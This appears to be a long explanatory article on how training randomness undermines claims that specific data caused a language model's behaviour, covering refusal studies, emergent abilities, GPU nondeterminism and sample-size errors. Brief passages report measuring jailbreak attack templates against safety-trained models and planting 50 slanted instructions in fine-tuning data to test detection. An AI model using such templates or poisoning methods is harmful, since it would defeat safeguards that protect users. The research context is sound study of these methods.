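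Several checks support the main result. The difference between sharing a base model and sharing only the data was almost the same when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others. It also appeared when two of them labeled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each reply. The hand labeling mattered because the automatic judge missed many refusals. Its labels implied that the models failed to refuse 52.8 percent of the time on average, but an audit of those labels lowered the estimate to 27.8 percent.

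The small effect of the data was found only by comparing general pretraining datasets. The 25 datasets differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication, but none was made by deliberately removing from another the examples suspected of causing the behavior. All 150 models were trained on the same safety examples, and deleting safety examples could change refusals much more.

### How often a model fails, and on which prompts

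Data mattered much more for a model's average non-refusal rate. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variance in this average across the 150 models to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed. The 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 12 to 70 percent for the data, 16 to 59 percent for the run and 11 to 37 percent for the post-training seed. They overlap too much to establish that data matters more than the run, but they show that all three matter.

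This is consistent with the correlations, because a correlation is unaffected by differences in the average. Suppose model A fails to refuse three prompts 10, 40 and 70 percent of the time, and model B fails to refuse them 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time. Their correlation is 1, although B's average is 10 points higher. If model C has rates of 70, 40 and 10 percent, it has the same average as A but fails most often on the prompt where A fails least.

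Changing the data seems to raise or lower the rates on many prompts together, like the difference between A and B. A new pretraining run seems to raise some rates and lower others, like the difference between A and C but less extreme. Many of those changes cancel out over 3,212 prompts, so the average moves less than the individual rates do. The data therefore largely determines how often a model fails, while the run largely determines which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues measured this pattern but didn't trace what in the data or the training process produces it.

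The averages still varied enough between runs to make single models misleading. Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes by non-refusal rate, first using the average of all six models per recipe and then using one model from each. The single models gave the opposite order in 23.4 percent of comparisons. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because each single model is also part of the six-model average it is checked against.

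A single model's average typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.44 percentage points. The recipes differed from one another by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Using three base models per recipe, each post-trained once, would reduce the error in a recipe's estimated average to 1.99 points.

The same error applies when an auditor compares a model trained on the full data with one trained after a deletion. If both vary as much as these models did, the standard error of the difference is 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points, so the non-refusal rate would have to change by nearly 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Deleting only a small part of the pretraining data may well have a smaller effect than that.

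A retraining test is more informative when the suspected data belongs to post-training, because the auditor can keep the base model and repeat only the later stages. Two assistants from the same base model had a correlation of 0.984, so a clear change in which prompts the new model refuses would be hard to attribute to the order of the examples. A small change in the average would still be ambiguous, because the post-training seed accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance in that average.

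### Abilities that some runs never acquire

For some abilities, runs' scores are bimodal, meaning they form two separate groups, as the scores of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models did on the hardest grammar sentences. If half the runs score near 0 percent and half near 100 percent, the average is about 50 percent, but no run scores near that. The share of runs in the upper group is called the occurrence rate.

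In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern by training the same small models dozens or hundreds of times. They wanted to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a score could jump because the larger size made the ability possible or because the larger model came from a luckier run.

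In one experiment, researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer numbers and a group that did badly. As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at the size where the successful group became the larger one. A researcher with one run per size would probably have seen a sudden improvement.

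In a second experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" In simple sentences, a model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. These rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move." All the questions in the training data fit both rules, although other training sentences favored one or the other.

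Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models for each setup and tested them on sentences where only the main-clause rule works. When 90 percent of the other sentences favored that rule, most of the six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 percent. The three-layer models formed a single group around 70 percent, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. When only 10 percent of the sentences favored the main-clause rule, the runs again split into two groups, one at 0 percent and the other between 80 and 100 percent. Even when all the sentences favored the main-clause rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

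In this experiment, changing the data changed how likely a run was to learn the rule. But if an auditor deleted some of the sentences that favor the main-clause rule, retrained once, and saw the score fall from 100 to 0 percent, the size of the drop would not show that the deletion caused it, because runs on the same data can differ by as much.

The two groups remained in all three tasks Zhao and colleagues studied when they repeated the analysis with the loss, a continuous measure of how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. They used the loss because an exact-match test counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure, which can make gradual differences look like sharp ones.

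The third task used larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Pretraining these repeatedly would have taken too much compute, so the researchers took the finished models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training with 80 seeds. The new training data mixed news with MMLU-style general-knowledge questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 percent, one group of runs still failed this way, while another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around 25 percent or higher.

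At 10 percent, the larger model no longer split into these groups, and all its runs scored around the guessing level or better. The distribution of ordinary training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so the loss did not reveal that runs had split on the exam. This experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining than the other two because all the runs inherited most of their weights from the same model. It also mainly shows that some runs learned an answer format and others did not, which is simpler than knowing the answers.

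*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in fully pretrained models, using ten Pythia seeds at each of the five sizes that van der Wal and colleagues had studied. In one task, the model sees the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and has to predict the final 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while others of the same size did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds succeeded.

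The ability also appeared at different times in different runs. In each successful run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. Larger models reached this point earlier on average. Whether a small model ends up with the ability may therefore depend on whether training lasted long enough for that run. As with BERT, shortening training to match a smaller dataset could then by itself make more runs fail.

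Baherwani and colleagues traced the sudden change to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on when predicting the next one. To repeat a sequence, a model needs heads that attend to the right earlier tokens. Before the change, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterward, some attended to the previous token and others to the token the model had to copy.

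To test whether these attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers copied the patterns of selected heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. Doing this with 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could already do most of the task once it attended to the right words. Learning which words to attend to was the difficult step, and chance affected when, or whether, a run learned this.

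This evidence covers only a few elementary tasks, each tested mainly with one prompt. When the researchers tried other prompts for the same task, the ability appeared at different times. These sudden gains are compatible with the stable benchmark scores that van der Wal and colleagues found, since different runs can get different questions right and still have the same average score.

### How far the results extend to larger models

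All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading assistants. The Pythia models had at most 410 million weights and the assistants in the refusal study had a billion, compared with 32 billion for the largest model that Ettinger and colleagues trained. Seed effects could be smaller or larger at that size.

The available comparisons don't settle which. Chang and colleagues repeated their refusal test for one of the 25 datasets with models of 150 million and 300 million weights. The advantage of sharing a base model over sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million, and 0.171 at one billion. This could be the beginning of a decline, but each figure rests on three pretraining runs, and the reported intervals cover variation across prompts but not across runs. In the Pythia collection, the only two outliers were models of the largest size.

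Zhao and colleagues give a reason to expect larger models to acquire any particular ability more reliably, but their experiments also suggest that size can introduce variation. Small models all failed at adding longer numbers, and success started to depend on the seed only once the models were large enough. A much larger model may acquire simple abilities in every run but harder ones, which no small model has, only in some.

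Testing this directly would require several full pretraining runs of a large model. Chang and colleagues cite one project that pretrained a model with 7 billion weights ten times, changing only the starting weights. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours. They know of no earlier study, at any size, that pretrained a model again on the same data, gave it the same safety training, and checked whether the new model failed on the same prompts.

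## Does fixing the seed solve the problem?

Retraining with the original seed would isolate the effect of the data only if the second run repeated every random choice of the first. In the notation Y(D, s), where D is the data and s is everything random in the run, the auditor could then compare Y(D, s₁) with Y(D′, s₁), and chance would contribute nothing to the difference. The second run usually doesn't repeat every choice, because deleting examples changes the order of the remaining ones and GPUs introduce tiny numerical differences that no seed controls.

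### Deleting examples reorders the rest

The order of the shuffled data depends on the number of examples as well as the seed. When the auditor deleted 2,000 nautical examples out of 200,000, the same seed put the remaining 198,000 in a very different order, because a typical shuffling routine draws each position from a range that depends on the size of the dataset. In the BERT experiments by Dodge and colleagues, changing only the data order produced almost the full spread between runs.

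The auditor could save the original order and delete the nautical examples from it, but the remaining examples would still move to earlier positions. Training updates the weights once per batch of examples. With 128 examples per batch, the first batch has a 72 percent chance of containing at least one nautical example. If that example is deleted, the next one moves up to fill the gap, and every later batch changes too. By the end of the pass, examples arrive almost 16 batches earlier, and the pass takes 1,547 steps instead of 1,563. Many recipes also shrink the updates steadily over the planned number of steps, so a shorter run changes the size of the updates too.

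Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by keeping the examples they want to remove in their batches with a weight of zero. Each update depends on a weighted sum over the batch, so these examples contribute nothing, and all the others keep their positions. Replacing each removed example with unrelated text would also preserve the order, but the new text could have its own effects on the model.

### Why identical runs drift apart

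Two runs with the same starting weights and the same data order can still differ, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, the first sum is 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and the second sum again rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Floating-point addition, the rounded arithmetic that computers use, is therefore not associative, meaning that, unlike in exact arithmetic, the grouping of the numbers can change the total. Training keeps more digits, but grouping still changes the last ones in the same way.

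A GPU speeds up a long sum by dividing it among many threads that work at the same time. In some GPU programs, or kernels, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on timing, so the last digits of the total vary from one execution to the next. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this, because the order isn't set by a random number generator.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen found that GPU rounding differences alone made models vary about as much as new starting weights did, even though a single GPU operation varied by only 0.003 percent in one of their tests. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only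 the data order varied, and 0.22 when only the GPU arithmetic varied. In all three cases, two models disagreed on nearly 11 percent of the test images.

To find out why, Summers and Dinneen switched off all randomness and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both models ended near 90 percent. But when they repeated the experiment with a different weight each time, the final models varied about as much as with any other source of randomness. They found the same pattern in a small language model. Training amplifies any change in the weights, so the size of the change makes little difference.

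These were small networks trained from scratch in 2021. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined when during training a network is this sensitive. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions with identical data order and no other randomness. They then measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise means the two networks settled on different solutions, and changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause one. The rise remained even after they reordered the neurons to match the networks as closely as possible, which suggests the networks computed different things.

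The same small changes had much less effect once training was 0.5 percent complete, and after the halfway point only very large changes still produced a rise in loss between the networks. Summers and Dinneen, however, found nearly full variation when they introduced randomness after 50 of 500 passes. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change. Summers and Dinneen also measured variation in accuracy, and two networks with no rise in loss between them can still answer individual questions differently. An auditor studying one behavior therefore can't assume that late changes don't affect it.

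Pretrained networks were generally far more stable, which helps an auditor who repeats only the fine-tuning. But more pretraining did not always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues had pretrained, the versions pretrained longest were the least stable on two tasks. They saw a similar decline in stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on math problems. In the image classifier, a wider network and a slower start to training reduced the early sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

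Switching off the variation in GPU arithmetic helps only if the developer did it before training the original model. An auditor who switches it off later gets a repeatable new run but can't recover the rounding of the original run. Switching it off also reduced speed by about 15 percent in tests by Summers and Dinneen.

### Pretraining twice from one seed

Chang and colleagues tested fixing the seed on a billion-weight language model. They pretrained one model from their refusal study twice more from scratch, with the same seed, the same starting weights, and the same data in the same order. Then they gave all the models the same safety training and compared their refusals as before.

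| What the two assistants share | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Pretraining data and seed, but not the run | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.814 |

Using the original seed closed only about 18 percent of the gap between separate runs and a shared one. Hardware differences probably don't explain the rest. The two new runs used the same type of GPU and the same software, yet their correlation with each other was 0.851, close to their correlations of 0.839 and 0.842 with the original.

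In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues trained three runs for 100 steps from the same weights and seed to see when they diverged. The weights differed by about 0.00025 percent after the first step and about 2 percent by step 100. They suspect the cause is the attention kernel, which adds numbers in a varying order, but they did not isolate it. After full training, the first same-seed rerun was 94 percent as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be.

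They also separated the two things the pretraining seed controls. One new run had the original starting weights but another run's data order, and a second had the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 when runs shared only the starting weights, 0.822 when they shared only the data order, and 0.823 when they shared neither.

This evidence comes from reruns of a single seed on one dataset, and the reported intervals cover variation across prompts but not across runs. The shared seed's small advantage also reversed on harmless prompts, where same-seed models had an average correlation of 0.819, compared with 0.851 for models from different seeds. An auditor who repeats pretraining should therefore expect reusing the original seed to remove little of the variation in what a model refuses.

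Post-training was much more repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of 12 assistants with the same base model and seed, but divided the work differently among the GPUs. The two versions' refusals had a correlation of 0.9999, compared with about 0.985 when the post-training seed changed. Refusal rates on the seven groups of prompts changed by at most 2.23 percentage points. However, these runs used unchanged data, and an auditor who deletes fine-tuning examples gets this repeatability only if the remaining examples also keep their original positions.

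Suppose the auditor makes the GPU arithmetic repeatable, gives the nautical examples zero weight and changes nothing else, and the habit disappears. The deletion must have caused the change, because nothing else differed. But if training magnifies small disturbances, deleting 2,000 soup recipes might have removed the habit too. Fixing the randomness therefore shows that the deletion mattered in this run, but not that the nautical content mattered or that other runs would respond the same way.

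### Claims about one model and claims about a recipe

The claim that data caused a behavior can be about a single run or about the training recipe. The run-level claim is that this particular model would have lacked the behavior if the same run had left out the data. The recipe-level claim is that the data raises the occurrence rate, so that p, the rate with the data, is greater than q, the rate without it.

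Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose the habit appears in 60 of 100 runs on the full data and in 60 of 100 runs with the same seeds after the nautical examples are deleted, but the deletion disturbs training so much that a seed's first result doesn't predict its second. About 36 seeds would then produce the habit both times, 24 only with the examples, 24 only without them, and 16 neither time. The run-level claim is true for each of the 24 models that had the habit only with the examples, even though the recipe-level claim is false because the examples don't make the habit more common.

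The run-level claim has an obvious appeal, because people use a particular model and want to know why it behaves as it does. Ilyas and Engstrom show why methods that predict the average can't fully answer this. If f is the output of a run and f̂ is a prediction from the data, the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can reduce the first part to zero. The second part, the variance between runs on the same data, becomes zero only if the researcher fixes every random choice. Ilyas and Engstrom add that perfect predictions for single models would also answer the recipe-level question, because a researcher could average them over many seeds. A researcher could not work out what happened in one run from a perfect prediction of the average.

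Their method, MAGIC, predicts the effect of a deletion without retraining. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each weight, by working backward through every saved step of training. The result is the metagradient. To predict the output after deleting a set of examples S, MAGIC assumes that the response stays proportional all the way down to a weight of 0:

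predicted output = original output − sum of ∂f/∂wᵢ over all examples i in S

One metagradient is enough to predict the effect of every possible deletion on that output, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out.

Ilyas and Engstrom checked the predictions by deleting random subsets of the data and retraining with the same randomness. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97 when they deleted 1 percent of the data. Two earlier methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom deleted more of the data, up to 20 percent, because the loss no longer changed in proportion to the deletions.

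These are strong results, but they depend on training being smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the effects of the data in those steps can't be traced. The workaround fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive at the very start of training. Each output also needs its own calculation, which takes about three to five times as much computation as training. The tests measured losses after random deletions, so they don't establish how well MAGIC would predict whether a behavior disappears after someone deletes the examples most likely to have caused it.

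One argument for recipe-level claims is that a developer who removes bad data usually trains a new model, with new random choices, and wants to know what to expect from it. A run-level result may depend on details as arbitrary as the order in which a GPU added numbers. A recipe-level result applies to future runs, and other researchers can check it without reproducing those details.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define data attribution as comparing the distribution of outcomes over runs on the full data with the distribution after a deletion. They call the difference distributional influence. The researcher chooses how to measure it, and some measures can miss a large change. Suppose a deletion lowers a habit's occurrence rate from 0.8 to 0.2. The average falls by 0.6, but the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the rate times one minus the rate, which is 0.16 both before and after. A researcher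 who compared only variances would therefore find no influence.

For graded outcomes, even the average effect across runs can leave out important information. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two suspected training examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points. Deleting the second raises it by 1 point, but only in a tenth of runs. The average gain is the same, but a developer who plans to retrain once has more reason to delete the first, while one who plans to train many models and keep the best has more reason to delete the second.

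Panda and colleagues therefore define influence as how easily an observer could tell from a run's outcome whether the training included the data. The observer can wrongly conclude that the data was missing or wrongly conclude that it was present. If the observer concludes that the data was missing whenever the habit is absent, and present otherwise, the rates of these errors are 1 − p and q. Panda and colleagues argue that when training is long and made up of many similar steps, the error rates approach those for telling apart two bell curves, so a single number, the distance between the curves, can summarize the influence.

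Measuring this directly would take hundreds of runs with and without the data. Panda and colleagues' method, f-INE, estimates it from one run. At many points during training, it compares how the model would learn from a batch that includes the suspected examples and from one that doesn't, and treats the results as samples from the two distributions. They tested it by adding 50 subtly negative instructions about Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B. More than 60 percent of them ranked in the top fifth, compared with 44 percent for a method that uses only averages. The scores also varied less across three training runs. The method appears useful for finding suspicious data, but it substitutes variation within a run for variation between runs. The test also did not show how often new models trained without those examples would lack the negative tone.

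### From occurrence rates to a single model

An auditor who knows the occurrence rates can learn something about the probability of necessity for a single model without repeating its run. This is the probability that a model with the behavior would have lacked it without the data. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far experiments can determine it. The earlier calculation of 92 percent for the nautical examples assumed that deleting them never creates the habit. Tian and Pearl's result doesn't require that assumption.

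Suppose 80 percent of runs have the habit with the examples and 20 percent have it without them, so p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. Imagine 100 sets of random choices, each used once with the full data and once with the reduced data. The full data produces 80 models with the habit. The reduced data produces only 20, so at most 20 of the original 80 could have kept it, and at least 60 must have lost it. For a model with the habit, the probability that it would have lacked the habit without the examples is therefore at least 60/80, or 0.75. In general, when p is greater than q:

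probability of necessity ≥ (p − q) / p

The probability of necessity also can't exceed the smaller of 1 and (1 − q)/p, because only a share 1 − q of runs lack the behavior when trained without the data. If deleting the data never creates the behavior, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit.

| p | q | Rise in occurrence rate, p − q | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 to 1 |
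| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A small rise in a behavior's occurrence rate can still explain why a particular model shows it. If data raises the rate of a rare behavior from 2 to 4 percent, the data was necessary for the behavior in at least half of the models that show it. By contrast, data that raises the rate from 70 to 100 percent was necessary in only 30 percent of the models, because the other 70 percent would have shown the behavior anyway.

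The calculation requires randomized assignment, as when chance decides which patients in a clinical trial receive the treatment. The auditor must decide which runs include the data without regard to how they are likely to turn out, which is easy when launching new runs with fresh seeds. The auditor does not have to reuse any seed, although pairing seeds can save runs. The limits hold however a run's random choices would have played out on the smaller dataset. The deployed model must also come from the same recipe and be an ordinary example of the runs that show the behavior. If the developer trained ten models and released one because of something related to the behavior, the result may not apply to it.

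Many outside investigators can't measure p and q. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what researchers can learn from different kinds of access. With the training procedure, they can retrain the model and measure how much an example contributed. With copies of the model saved during training, they can trace the example's effect as training progressed. With only the final model and the training data, they can continue training with and without the example, repeat this with several random orders, and average the difference. This last method measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which Wei and colleagues treat as a separate question because it doesn't establish whether the example caused the behavior in the first place.

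An investigator who wants to explain a deployed model's behavior usually needs the run-level claim, because the complaint concerns that model. The original run can rarely be repeated exactly, so the practical way to support the claim is to estimate p and q from new runs and report the probability of necessity. If the investigator also has to recommend a fix, the recipe-level rates themselves matter too. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the nautical examples were probably necessary for the habit in the deployed model, but a replacement trained without them would still have a 20% chance of ending its replies with "as the sailors say".

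## What does a single retrained model without the behavior show?

A single retrained model without the behavior usually shows very little. It is strong evidence only if nearly every run on the full data has the behavior, and an auditor with one original model and one retrained model doesn't know whether that's true.

### How far one result should move an auditor

A result supports one explanation over another to the extent that it was more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing one probability by the other. If the 2,000 nautical examples are necessary for the habit, q = 0, and a model trained without them is certain to lack it. If they are irrelevant, q = p, and the new model lacks the habit with probability 1 − p, exactly as a run on the full data would. For a retrained model without the habit,

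likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − p)

The auditor multiplies the earlier odds by this number. The last column below shows the updated belief of someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before retraining.

| Occurrence rate on the full data, p | Chance that a same-data rerun lacks the habit | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the examples are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 1.4 | 59% |
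| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99% |

The result supports the causal claim most strongly when the claim is that the examples are strictly necessary for the habit. If a small fraction q of runs acquire the habit even without the examples, the ratio is (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is always smaller than under strict necessity. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, it is 2.4.

Uncertainty about p brings the ratio closer to its low values. If an auditor thinks p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, the chance that an irrelevant deletion leaves a model without the habit is 70 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. The average is 40 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.5, much closer to the 1.4 for p = 0.3 than to the 10 for p = 0.9. The auditor therefore needs evidence that p is high, because believing that it might be is not enough.

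The calculation also leaves out the possibility that deleting any 2,000 examples would have removed the habit. Under that explanation, as under the auditor's, the retrained model would be certain to lack the habit, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. One retrained model therefore can't distinguish between them, however high p is.

### Why the behaviors people investigate may be rare

Auditors investigate behaviors they notice in a particular model, not behaviors picked at random, and a model has many chances to acquire something odd. If a training recipe has 1,000 possible quirks that each appear in 2 percent of runs and 10 that each appear in 90 percent, a model will have, on average, 20 of the rare quirks and 9 of the common ones.

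| Kind of quirk | Number possible | Occurrence rate | Expected in one model | Of these, expected to be missing from a same-data rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 19.6 |
| Common | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| All | 1,010 | | 29 | 20.5 |

A typical model from this recipe has 29 quirks, 20 of which the recipe rarely produces. If the auditor is equally likely to notice any of the 29, the chance that a rerun on unchanged data lacks the noticed quirk is 20.5/29, or about 71 percent. A single retrained model without the quirk therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, although the ratio would be 10 for the ten quirks that the recipe produces reliably.

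The numbers are invented, and nobody has counted the possible quirks of a real training recipe. But rare quirks can make up most of what an auditor sees whenever there are enough of them, whatever the exact numbers are.

How the auditor noticed the habit also affects the estimate of p, which is probably high if several earlier versions of the assistant had the habit and probably low if it stood out because sibling models lacked it.

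In their refusal experiments, Chang and colleagues measured how often behaviors selected in this way recur. In a separate pretraining run, 60.9 percent of consistent failures recurred, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. When only the post-training seed changed, 75 percent recurred, which corresponds to a ratio of 4.

More extreme selection made recurrence less likely. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, which are stock texts that wrap a harmful request, and found the one that worked best on each model. The best template for one model was also the best for a model from another pretraining run in only 27 percent of pairs, compared with 67 percent when the two models shared a pretraining run. Each template's score is based on only 5 to 24 prompts, so noise in the scores explains some of these changes.

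Large differences were more consistent across runs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, a model from another run on the same data reversed the order 25.3 percent of the time. For leads above 20 points, it did so 8.9 percent of the time. A very pronounced habit may likewise be more likely than a faint one to reappear in a retrained model, but it may not always do so.

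The discovery run, in which the auditor noticed the habit, also should not count as a control, because it was selected for having the habit. If the auditor adds four same-data reruns and none has the habit, the estimated rate is 0 out of 4. Counting the discovery run raises the estimate to 1 out of 5, or 20 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent, that is ten times too high, and four reruns would all lack the habit about 92 percent of the time.

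Statisticians call this error circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, researchers find no overall change in the firing of a group of neurons, so they split the group by how active each neuron was at the start. The neurons that started low then seem to become more active, but some of them were put in that group because their first reading was unusually low, and they would have measured higher the next time anyway. The nautical habit has the same problem in the opposite direction. The auditor chose it because it was present, so it may be weaker or absent in a retrained model anyway.

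Collecting new replies from the discovery run removes only part of this bias. Chang and colleagues used half of each model's replies to find the tenth of prompts on which it failed most, and the other half to measure its failure rate on them. This stops a lucky sample of replies from inflating the measurement, but it can't correct for a lucky training run, because both halves come from the same model.

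### Ten thousand replies from one model are one run

An auditor can collect 10,000 replies from the retrained model and get a very narrow confidence interval for how often it shows the habit, but that interval applies only to that model. The claim that the nautical examples promote the habit is about the training recipe, and for that claim the auditor has only one training run with the examples and one without.

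Biologists have dealt with this confusion for about a century. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, describe a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each gives ten measurements, as does weighing the brains of five males and five females once each. The researcher needs the second set, because the first can't separate the effect of sex from any other difference between the two animals. Treating repeated measurements as separate animals is called pseudoreplication, and no later statistical analysis can fix it.

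In general, the sample size is the number of experimental units. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines an experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. As Lazic and colleagues put it, "sample size is where you randomise". A deletion applies to a whole training run, so the run is the experimental unit, and the replies are only what the auditor measures.

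The closest biological parallel is an experiment in which researchers treat pregnant animals and measure their offspring. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 studies of this kind. Only 22 percent counted the sample correctly, 46 percent had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell. Pseudoreplication is common even in a field where regulators have published clear guidance, which machine learning lacks.

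For R models with n independent replies each, the error in an estimated average rate has two sources:

variance of the estimate = (variance between runs) / R + (variance between replies) / (R × n)

Collecting more replies per model reduces only the second term. In the refusal study, each model gave 64,240 replies. Random variation among that many replies would give the average non-refusal rate a standard error of at most 0.2 percentage points. A single model's actual error was 3.44 points, about 17 times as large.

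Scores for a much larger fine-tuned model also varied between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 36-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in Greek, using three seeds and otherwise identical settings. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual margin of error for a 1,000-question test is 3.4 points either way, but that doesn't account for the effect of changing the seed, which moved the score by as much as 7.7 points here.

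The three models failed to give their answer in the requested format on 10, 41 and 3 percent of questions, a far wider spread than in their scores. A developer who happened to train the second model first might have blamed part of the data, deleted it, retrained, and got a model like the third. The fall from 41 to 3 percent would have seemed to prove that the deleted data caused the failures.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written down five conclusions about better data and training schedules when they ran this control, and they had to drop all five. Some behaviors varied little between seeds, though. All three models reasoned in Greek almost without exception, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. A single retrained model that stopped reasoning in Greek would therefore have been much better evidence than one that started using the right answer format. Still,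 three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. The standard deviation of the score was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

Averaging over several runs doesn't help if the analysis then ignores how much they differ. Sellam and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in their BERT models by swapping gendered pronouns in the training text. They trained 25 seeds with the altered text added at the end of pretraining, which gave an average bias score of 0.256, and 25 with it used from the start, which gave 0.192. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when the analysis allowed only for chance in the seeds, 0.053 when it allowed only for chance in the 60 test occupations, and 0.132 when it allowed for both, so the apparent improvement could easily be noise. An auditor whose interval covers only variation among prompts also leaves out variation among seeds.

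What counts as a new run depends on which training stage used the deleted data. If the auditor deletes pretraining data, pretrains once, and then post-trains five assistants from that base model, the five assistants count as one run. If the auditor deletes fine-tuning data, five fine-tuning runs from one base model count as five, but they support a conclusion only about that base model. Lazic and colleagues make the same point about mice. Comparing one outbred strain with one inbred strain can't show that outbred mice are smarter in general, however many animals the researcher tests from each.

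### When has a behavior disappeared?

The auditor also has to decide how many replies without the phrase are enough to conclude that a model lacks the habit. If a model uses the phrase in a fraction r of its replies, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − r)ⁿ. By the rule of three, the highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. Zero out of 100 replies is therefore compatible with a rate near 3 percent. At that rate, an assistant that gives a million replies a day would use the phrase about 30,000 times a day.

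Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that recording no events doesn't show that a drug is free of a suspected effect, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed. The original Qwen model reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the rule to put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on how often it does so.

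A usable definition of "disappeared" therefore includes a rate and a number of replies, both set in advance. If the auditor counts the habit as lost when its rate is below 1 percent, 300 replies without the phrase are enough to conclude that it is lost, but 100 are too few.

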